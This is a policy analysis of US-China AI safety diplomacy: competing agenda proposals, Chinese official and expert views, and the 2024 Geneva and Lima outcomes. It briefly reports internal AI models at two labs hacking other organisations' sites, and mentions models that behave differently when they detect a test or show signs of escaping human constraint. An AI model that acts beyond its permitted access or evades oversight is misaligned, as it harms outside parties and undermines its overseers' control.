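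Experts outside government can keep discussing a subject until officials are ready to take it up. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* partly credits the 2024 nuclear statement to nongovernmental experts, who kept up a halting dialogue while formal contact had lapsed. R. David Edelman has spent seven years in one such dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua University. In Hass and Edelman (2026), *From Geneva*, he explains that it lets experts try out ideas that their governments remain free to disown. Hass adds that progress came in jumps, after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. That may well be true, but people running a fruitless dialogue would make the same claim. Chan argues that official talks are still necessary because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top".

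Contacts can also fail just when they are needed. Jay Kimmel recalls in a September 2026 essay, *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, that China's military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary during the 2023 spy balloon incident, although a line existed for that purpose. China had suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues the year before, after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan. Knight and Singer suggest that a third country could act as a go-between during such periods, and name Britain, whose AI Security Institute has the expertise. Britain might keep technical discussion going for months, but would be less useful in the first hour of an incident.

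### Loss of control first

The most ambitious proposal is *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz wrote for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, shortly before the September talks. They would put loss of control first and ask Beijing outright whether it would consider "pacing the frontier", meaning deliberate steps to moderate the speed of AI development. They think the work of keeping AI under control is limited more by time than by money or chips, and that AI systems that help build their successors leave even less time for it.

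They had fresh evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. OpenAI's incident involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Conner and his colleagues wanted the American delegation to open with a technical briefing on it and take questions from the Chinese. They hoped the talks would then lead to five things:

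1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings;
2. a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster;
3. a regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that developers should openly publish research on alignment and on controlling models;
5. a statement by the two presidents on loss of control.

They think the Communist Party would join talks out of concern for its own survival. In their view, the party probably believes it can manage China's own developers, and so has more to fear from an American company that rushes out an uncontrollable model under commercial pressure. This is a guess about Chinese thinking. If it is right, it counters McGuire's argument, because Chinese leaders who already fear American AI have a reason to talk about safety without any widening of the gap.

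The proposal to publish safety research is the strongest of the five. If Chinese developers adopted American methods for keeping models under control, Americans would be safer even if China published nothing in return. The proposal therefore comes close to passing Senator Banks's test of whether a policy is worth adopting unilaterally. The main reservation is that some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, as Bucknall and colleagues point out.

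Pacing is much harder to fit into an exchange. A country that slows down alone loses ground, so each government would want the other to slow down too, which would return them to the kind of negotiation that MacCarthy and Schonander are trying to avoid. On 8 September, Bessent dismissed a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". At the October discussion, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejected arms control as a frame for now. He said the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, and he thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

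Officials can discuss loss of control without discussing speed. At the same event, Sheehan suggested that they compare how to test models that may behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build sandboxes, the closed environments where developers try out models. The July incidents make sandboxes a fairly concrete subject.

Kimmel, a former US diplomat, tried to find out which topics might be workable in talks with Chinese negotiators. Seven former officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China and six people from unofficial AI safety dialogues rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials saw a better-than-even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about nearly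 every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, weapons-related misuse, biosecurity controls on models, non-state groups and nuclear risk ranked highest.

Loss of control is not among those leading topics, which favours MacCarthy and Schonander's order of business over the Center for American Progress's. A sample of thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and referrals can't settle the question. Still, those who had attended official talks with China were more pessimistic, and the proposals for quick results come mostly from others.

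### The proposals compared

The table, which includes McGuire's proposal for comparison, shows broad agreement on what to exclude and much less on what the talks should produce first.

| Proposal | Agenda | Participants | Exclusions | First product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings | Cyber threats, weapons-related misuse, reliability failures | Senior officials paired with technical experts | Chips, pressure on open-source policy, access to US models | A regular exchange of testing and safety practice |
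| Sheehan | Tests for dangerous capabilities, including loss of control; lessons from regulation | Officials, with unofficial dialogues for less sensitive subjects | Bargaining over chips; techniques that mainly add capability | Shared approaches to testing |
| Singer | Testing for extreme risks | Officials, working with frontier developers | "Chips for safety"; sensitive prompts and biological knowledge | Best practice on red teaming |
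| Hass and Chan | Misuse by non-state groups, AI incidents | Governments, through formal and informal channels | Binding rules | Voluntary guidelines, limited sharing on misuse, a hotline |
| Kimmel | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats | Officials, advised by companies, scientists and safety groups | Export controls, censorship | A working group that starts by sharing information |
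| Center for American Progress | Loss of control, pacing | Officials, scientists, companies and safety groups | Long arguments over chips and distillation | A "red phone", a definition of serious threats, a working group |
| McGuire | Models with certain dangerous capabilities | Officials | Chips | Working relationships |

By October, hopes for the next official meeting were modest. Sheehan wanted a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents, and Chan thought both were feasible.

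### Theatre, leakage and stalling

Both governments might want to talk without acting. Kimmel, who favours talks, lists what they could gain: an extra item for a thin summit statement, an image as a responsible power, or a delay to binding rules. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement soon failed. Kimmel says this was because it could not be enforced and its wording depended on "intent", which neither government trusted the other to judge. Talks on AI could run into similar problems. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which can mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

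Supporters mostly answer that better preparation would help. Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic groundwork, which left the delegations with different ideas of what to discuss. Kimmel would begin with one or two topics and have each government describe incidents it has observed and what it learned from them.

That would give the meetings some content, but if neither side promises anything, no single meeting can clearly fail. One test comes from Sheehan, who says Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls. A stricter test would be whether Beijing sends people who run safety tests themselves, and whether they ever describe a failure that outsiders did not already know about.

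A more technical worry is that talks could leak dangerous knowledge. To learn whether a model can do something dangerous, testers may have to get it to do that thing, and anyone who learns their method learns how to do the same. Knight and Singer therefore propose sharing how to run a test but not its contents. Officials could discuss how to organise a red team, or how to use harmless substances as stand-ins in a laboratory study of bioweapons risk. They would not disclose the prompts that defeat a safeguard or the biological knowledge that makes an answer dangerous.

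Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, so someone has to judge each case, and the companies best placed to judge have interests of their own. The objection that talks could pass know-how to China still has some force against the Brookings agenda, because Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to cooperate on than written protocols. Know-how could also flow to the United States. Sheehan points out that China has spent four years building a system for registering and testing models, and thinks American officials could learn from it without copying its censorship.

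Some hawks argue that long talks reward stalling because they prolong the status quo, which Beijing often prefers. This is a serious danger in a negotiation, where each government holds back while it waits for terms. A technical exchange doesn't require either government to hold back, and BIS could tighten a chip rule on the morning of a meeting. China would gain from delay only if American officials began postponing controls to keep the talks going. Beall answers the pessimists differently, arguing that Geneva produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that by May 2026 it had some. His case for talks therefore relies on much of the same reasoning as the case for pressure.

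### Where this camp meets McGuire

McGuire and the supporters of technical talks agree almost entirely about the next meeting. They would all devote it to shared dangers and leave out chips. MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire's view that even tighter export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", and they invite other China hawks to support the talks on the same basis. Their proposal takes no position on whether BIS should tighten the controls, so a hawk can accept all of it and still lobby for new chip rules.

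The disagreement is over what talks can do on their own. McGuire doesn't expect them to change Beijing's outlook. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal doesn't depend on that change, because they ask only for measures that each government already has its own reasons to take. Their one condition is that nobody use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. McGuire could meet that condition in the talks themselves, but his wider policy is designed to hold back Chinese AI, so Chinese officials would have to be willing to treat the talks and the policy as separate.

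## What Beijing wants from AI talks

Each American camp relies on a guess about Chinese motives. McGuire thinks Beijing comes to safety talks looking for technology. MacCarthy and Schonander assume that Chinese officials worry enough about the dangers of AI to discuss them even while Washington withholds chips. Chinese officials and scholars have written a good deal about what they want, and regulators in Beijing also address AI risk at home, where doing so wins no American concessions.

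### The official position

Beijing wants to negotiate as an equal. On 28 September 2026, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry described the new AI dialogue as part of a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The White House also talks about strategic stability, but Liu (2026) explains in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that the two governments mean different things by it. In Washington the phrase often means lowering the risk of a clash between rivals. As Foreign Minister Wang Yi uses it, the phrase also means that each country should keep competition within "proper limits" and respect the other's "core interests" and path of development. American efforts to hold back Chinese AI would presumably break those terms,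 even if the two governments agreed on safety.

Beijing opposes the chip controls outright and blames them for the lack of progress on safety. Qing Yuan makes this case in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Without naming the United States, Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of splitting the global AI supply chain with repeated unilateral export controls. Qing Yuan argues that this reduces trust between the major powers, which can then make little progress on military AI or joint risk assessment. On this view, the controls would hinder talks even if chips were kept off the agenda.

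Chinese officials also want AI rules to come from the United Nations and other bodies in which developing countries have a say. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to coordinate countries' development plans, rules and technical standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* records that Xi had promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit the previous autumn.

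On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, called for countries to coordinate vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency responses within a multilateral framework, according to Sina Finance's *AI Safety Challenges Need All Countries to Face Them Together* (2026). Beijing also wants each government to remain free to choose its own approach to regulation. That would protect China's censorship rules but make common safety standards harder to agree on.

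The demand that AI remain under human control is older than the current talks, but Xi made it more specific in July, when he spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that she believes this was his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones, which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as misuse. But Arcesati is not sure that China's leaders share international safety researchers' fears about models whose goals diverge from their developers' intentions.

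### What Chinese experts advise

Chinese specialists published many proposals around the time of Trump's May visit to Beijing. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several of them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a broad framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and wanted the governments to compare safety evaluations, agree on terminology, run parallel exercises and set up a way to communicate about incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander could endorse most of this.

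Xiao's Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao was more ambitious. He wanted to build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and working out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wanted Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines for its use. His agenda for the civilian talks included runaway AI agents, terrorist misuse, jobs, climate change and public health.

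*Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (2025), by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warned a year earlier against using nuclear diplomacy as a starting point. It argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons hides differences in how the two technologies work and cause harm, and encourages people to see the United States and China as a new Cold War pair and overlook everyone else. This criticism applies mainly to plans to govern AI in general as if it were a weapon. It largely doesn't apply to Sun's first step, which concerns actual nuclear weapons.

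Advisers also differ over how much the two countries can settle alone. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argued that only China and the United States have the resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective AI governance. They warned that losing control of AI could set off nuclear, biological or financial crises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that governance has to include the Global South and cannot become a closed club of technological powers. She favoured bilateral exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and red teaming, but only if they were reciprocal. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that Washington alone had defined.

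Cai added that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of talent. McGuire wants to cut off Chinese developers' remote access to American computing power. Even if he and Cai accepted the same agenda for a meeting, they could still disagree about whether Washington was acting in good faith outside the meeting.

Three research assistants at Cai's centre, Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, gave chips more weight in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), calling the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test" of both countries' sincerity in AI dialogue. They also list dangers the two countries share, including the misuse of powerful models and threats to financial systems. The proposals from Xiao and Sun, as Concordia AI summarises them, don't mention chips. Chen Xia, a columnist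 in Shandong, was the most cynical. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit he predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", because Washington would not give way on what China "truly cares about", namely access to technology and relief from export controls.

Readers in Washington can find support for either theory in this range of opinion, but none of it is government policy. Concordia AI thinks such writing helps shape the domestic debate, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that academic discussion seems to have had limited influence on Chinese policymaking. The government's requirements for its own companies are therefore better evidence.

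### Rules, warnings and company practice

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, has addressed the most extreme risks mainly through guidance. In 2025, two bodies under it published the second version of an AI Safety Governance Framework. It did not bind companies, but the Carnegie Endowment thought it could foreshadow technical standards and perhaps regulation. A third version followed in September 2026. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, said it names both loss of control and malicious use in an interview with a Chinese outlet, *If AI Has a 20 Percent Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (2026). The interview's title suggests that Chinese editors don't treat existential risk as a forbidden subject. The State Council, China's cabinet, also addressed AI risk in a November 2025 white paper on arms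 control, which called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

China has been quicker to issue binding rules on everyday harms. In April 2026, the internet regulator and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions that tightened protections for children and softened several other provisions, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Testing has also leaned toward everyday harms. The newsletter ChinAI describes a Chinese state institute's safety benchmark with categories such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". But the institute's early 2025 update covered only hallucinations, or facts invented by the models.

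China still has no national AI law, as Caixin's *China Will Speed Up Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes. The country's planning agency promised in July to speed one up, according to IT Home's *China's Planning Agency Will Speed Up the AI Law* (2026), and made a similar promise in November. Wang Ruomeng then said that the government plans safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, Zhou's *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs* (2026) reports. The government will also push developers and operators to disclose risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities. Such reporting would help the talks with Washington, since Beijing cannot warn Washington about an accident that a company has not reported.

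In the same announcement, Wang reassured companies by promising transition periods, lower compliance costs and "regulatory sandboxes", in which they can try out products with more room for error. The harms he discussed in most detail were lost jobs, discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence on AI. These are serious domestic concerns, but American negotiators most want to discuss other risks, and nothing in Zhou's account suggests that the law will require tests for loss of control.

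Two weeks later, Qing Yuan wrote in *Qiushi* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan warned that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The blogger adds that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as something like a burst of intelligence.

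On 27 November the journal's editors reprinted that part of the essay online as *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), leaving out the complaint about export controls. The warning would be hard to explain purely as a bid for American chips, because the party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, in Chinese.

Still, the warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and the proposed remedies are mild by comparison. Qing Yuan calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but does not ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan also wants international cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, so that governments can build trust. That starting point suggests the author does not think human survival is in near-term danger.

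Chinese developers have taken some precautions, mostly against hacking, despite the commercial drawbacks. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay puts China's lead in open-model downloads at risk. Chinese models accounted for 17.1 percent of these downloads worldwide over the past year, against 15.8 percent for American ones, according to Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from October also mention a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot AI's Kimi model.

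The same companies are competing hard to build the abilities that make such precautions necessary. Chinese developers were tuning open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks while some American labs slowed releases over security risks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai says this work helps defenders and that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

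Loss of control gets less attention. In May, Concordia AI found from its own tests of leading models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Both companies and their American competitors are working towards the process that Qing Yuan warned about.

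### Chips, delegations and influence abroad

McGuire's strongest evidence that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology is still its complaints in Geneva about chip controls. The Fudan researchers' test of sincerity and Qing Yuan's essay show that safety talks and chip controls were still being linked in 2026. But the record on the H200 doesn't fit the idea that Beijing simply wants American hardware. By the time of the May summit, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, and Nvidia had delivered none.

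Zhang, Yu and Li attribute the reluctance to the conditions Washington attached. The US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which raises Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. They argue that accepting these terms could amount to recognising American authority over the supply chain. Beijing also has an industry to protect, since Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 percent of domestic shipments in 2025.

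Beijing has been slow to take the American chips on offer, so it seems to care less about getting them than about reducing its dependence and escaping American conditions. Access to chipmaking equipment would serve those goals better than another shipment of finished chips. McGuire could therefore still be right that Beijing wants technology from the talks.

China's choice of negotiators is weaker evidence than it appears that Beijing sees AI safety as a bargaining chip. Trade and finance officials will naturally raise trade, but they lead the American team too, so the same inference would apply to Washington.

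China's campaign for international leadership offers better evidence of a second motive. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, around the World AI Conference in July. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the new organisation in Shanghai is meant to compete with Washington on global governance and to get developing countries using Chinese technology. She doubted that it would gain much traction until a broader range of countries joined.

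China is also writing technical standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of the 78 standards are for specific industries, such as smart cities and manufacturing, where a standard can help Chinese firms sell their products. China has also worked with several other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. That guideline could both reduce harm and increase Chinese influence.

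Washington has similar ambitions. In May, Bessent talked about putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and then rolling them out to the world, in remarks the Fudan researchers quote from Reuters. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that by August the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between American and Chinese AI frameworks. Few people in Washington take these ambitions as evidence that Bessent's worries about terrorists are insincere.

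### How to tell the motives apart

Beijing can fear AI and still want American technology, partly because different parts of the Chinese government have different concerns. The commerce ministry handles trade disputes, the internet regulator writes about loss of control of AI, and security officials worry about depending on American suppliers. A delegation that includes or answers to several of them will probably raise both AI risk and access to American technology.

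Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggests in the DigiChina forum how the two motives might grow together. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, credible leadership abroad requires China to engage with the risks that other countries worry about. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. If she is right about its cause, that complicates McGuire's case, because pushing Chinese developers further behind could make the dangers seem distant again.

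A Chinese official who feared AI could give the same speech as one who only wanted chips, so speeches won't show which motive is behind Beijing's interest in talks. Situations in which the two officials would act differently are more useful evidence.

| Situation | If Beijing fears the risk for its own sake | If Beijing mainly wants technology |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens chip controls | It protests but keeps the next AI meeting | It postpones the meeting until Washington offers licences |
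| A Chinese open-weight model proves dangerous | Regulators delay or block its publication | They let the company publish it and win users abroad |
| A Chinese AI agent causes an incident overseas | Officials use the alert channel early | They keep quiet unless a warning brings some advantage |
| Legislators finish the AI law | It requires tests for loss of control and weapons-related misuse | It leaves those risks to voluntary guidance |
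| Washington offers to share a safety technique | Chinese developers adopt it | Negotiators ask for chips or model access as well |

If Chinese officials kept meeting American officials after a new round of export controls, it would be hard to argue that they came only for chips. A walkout would seem to support McGuire's view, but China has previously suspended talks it had an interest in to punish Washington over Taiwan. Silence after an incident would also be ambiguous, because officials hide accidents out of embarrassment as well as calculation.

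China's restrictions on exporting AI, which Concordia AI analysed in October, could reflect concern about unsafe models or about losing know-how. When reports of possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models appeared in the summer, Arcesati could not tell which of the two worried Beijing. A rule that applied only to foreigners would point to concern about know-how, while one that kept a dangerous model from Chinese users as well would be much better evidence of concern about safety.

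China's AI law may be the fairest test of the claim that Beijing discusses safety only to obtain technology, since Beijing will write the law mainly for Chinese companies and has no need to trade its contents for chips. One senior Chinese legal scholar has proposed letting the central government pause the development or deployment of systems that pose an existential risk, according to Concordia AI. If legislators adopted that proposal and regulators then used the power against a leading Chinese company, the claim would be very hard to sustain. A law without such a power would be weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a government can fear a technology and still decide that falling behind is worse.

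## What official contact produced from 2023 to 2025

Before 2026, American and Chinese leaders discussed AI risk at two summits, and their officials held one meeting on it. The two governments also signed or refused to sign a handful of international texts. McGuire cites this record to show that Beijing uses talks to complain about chips, while supporters of technical talks cite it to show that a modest result is possible. The test of each event is whether it changed what either government did. A statement of existing policy matters mainly if the government had previously refused to make it.

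### One sentence at Woodside

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) had one sentence on AI, which committed the two governments to improving AI safety through official talks. China announced simply that the presidents had agreed to establish such talks, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment called this outcome modest at the time, since neither government had made clear what the talks would cover or what form they would take.

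Earlier that year, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the administration would seek a global accord on AI and nuclear weapons, as reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Under the accord, no AI program could ever authorise a nuclear strike without a human taking part in the decision. China did not agree to this at Woodside.

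The summit led to the two governments' first meeting on AI, which took six months to arrange. The presidents had also agreed to restore contact between their top generals, who had already spoken on the phone by December, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

### Who went to Geneva, and what they said

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang Yi had agreed in Beijing the month before. American officials stressed in advance that US policies would not be up for negotiation, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024). They also told reporters that they expected no concrete agreements, according to *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (Global Times, 2024).

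Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team.

McGuire says American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats who complained about chip controls. His account deserves some weight because he was a deputy in the office that Chhabra ran, but the official lists of participants support only part of it. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, which also included agencies that regulate and promote AI in China. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the ministries of science and industry, the planning agency and the internet regulator, as well as the foreign ministry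 and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

McGuire's claim that Washington sent technical experts is also open to question. Brookings agrees with him, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council staffed the channel, and finds technical expertise "sorely lacking in Geneva". Chhabra and Center had technology in their job titles, but they made policy and did not test models. The official readouts name only the delegation leaders and their agencies, so either side may also have brought specialists.

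The Chinese readout confirms the complaint. In the translation published by Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI. According to the same readout, both delegations also presented their views of the risks and their own measures to govern the technology, and China wanted the United Nations to play the leading role. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Associated Press reported both complaints in an article that PBS published as *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The readouts alone suggest that each delegation spent part of the day on AI risk and part of it protesting, but they don't show how long either delegation spent on each.

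Even the subject of the meeting is in doubt. Brookings describes it as focused on military applications, but neither readout mentions any. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024) reported that American officials had presented the talks as part of a broader civilian discussion of AI safety. The talks are also not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

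Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives the most favourable account. He concedes that the Geneva meeting had no significant results but says the two delegations identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. He doesn't name these areas, and the readouts don't list them. He also has a reason to present the meeting favourably, because his own staff led it.

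The Geneva talks therefore fail the test, at least on the public evidence. Neither government announced a rule, a shared method or a point of contact afterwards, and nobody has identified a later decision that resulted from the discussion. The officials may have learned something about each other's thinking, as Sheehan and other supporters of technical talks would hope, but they had little chance to check it in a single day.

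### Why there was no second round

When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, he and Wang Yi agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The second round had not taken place when Biden's term ended less than five months later, and neither government has given a public reason. With an American election ten weeks away, Beijing may have seen little point in briefing officials who would soon be gone, though that is a guess.

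The State Department post that Center had held and the channel itself both ended with the change of administration. Asia Society blames the loss of the channel mainly on staffing. No agency with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on its findings had taken charge of the talks, so when the political appointees left, nobody remained who was responsible for them. This convincingly explains why the channel was easy to drop, but not why the new administration chose to drop it. A president who wanted the talks could have handed them to someone else, as Trump eventually did with Bessent.

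A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, warned that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the US-China relationship, and that officials would have to manage disputes over other subjects as well as chips.

In May 2026, McGuire could still describe the Geneva meeting as the only dialogue of its kind. Washington and Beijing had not tried the regular specialist meetings that MacCarthy and Schonander propose. Geneva is therefore good evidence that a poorly prepared meeting achieves little, but much weaker evidence about what a well-prepared series would achieve.

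### How the Lima statement came about

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

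Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so the effort began before Geneva. He says it took so long because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia on the issue. Just before Geneva, Washington was still urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024).

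At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, two months before Lima, China declined to endorse a text on military AI that contained a nuclear clause. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he would not speak for Beijing and replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

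The wording may partly explain why China accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul text. The Seoul text called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. "Informing" a decision could include satellites, radar and the software that interprets them. In Lima, the presidents spoke only of the decision itself, so China could agree without saying anything about how it builds its warning systems. China may also have preferred to make a statement with Washington alone, as an equal, rather than sign a document that America and its allies had promoted.

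Xi also complained about American chip controls in Lima, and Sullivan told reporters that Biden had been frank about keeping them. Beijing still agreed to the statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though it got no chips in return. That weakens the inference McGuire draws from the complaints in Geneva.

### What the two governments took on

The presidents signed nothing in Lima. Each government put the nuclear sentence in its own readout, without definitions, a procedure for checking compliance or a date for another meeting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) includes that sentence but omits a second sentence from the American readout, about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The ministry added an equivalent later that day, in *An Overview of the Meeting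 Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). This was a small concession. China often resists the word "responsible" in texts on military technology because it considers the term politically charged, as an analyst explained in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

The presidents' nuclear sentence in Lima contained nothing new for Washington, whose own policy was already broader. The Biden administration had promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. In October 2024 it had also forbidden using AI to bypass existing launch procedures, according to Nover (2024), *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

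Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance Trump would keep to the statement, but the policy outlasted the change of government. According to the Arms Control Association, Congress wrote a version of it into the defence authorisation act for 2025, and the Trump administration reaffirmed it in May 2026. However, the administration repeated the 2022 wording, which refers to "informing" the decision, so the Lima statement probably did little to keep the policy in place.

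China's wording changed, at least for a while. Beijing had called at the United Nations for human control of "relevant weapon systems" as early as 2021, according to Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). In Lima, it applied the principle to nuclear weapons by name, but its November 2025 white paper on arms control went back to the older, vaguer phrase. Saalman sees this as a posture "subject to ambiguity and change". A Chinese official could reasonably answer that "all relevant weapons systems" includes nuclear ones, but the white paper was an obvious place to repeat what Xi said in Lima if Beijing had wanted to strengthen it.

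No public evidence shows that China's conduct changed. Sullivan did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to an AI system. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, found no sign that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its command systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he calls the consensus on human control encouraging but non-binding. In MacCarthy and Schonander's reading, if Beijing never meant to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons, it gave up nothing by saying so.

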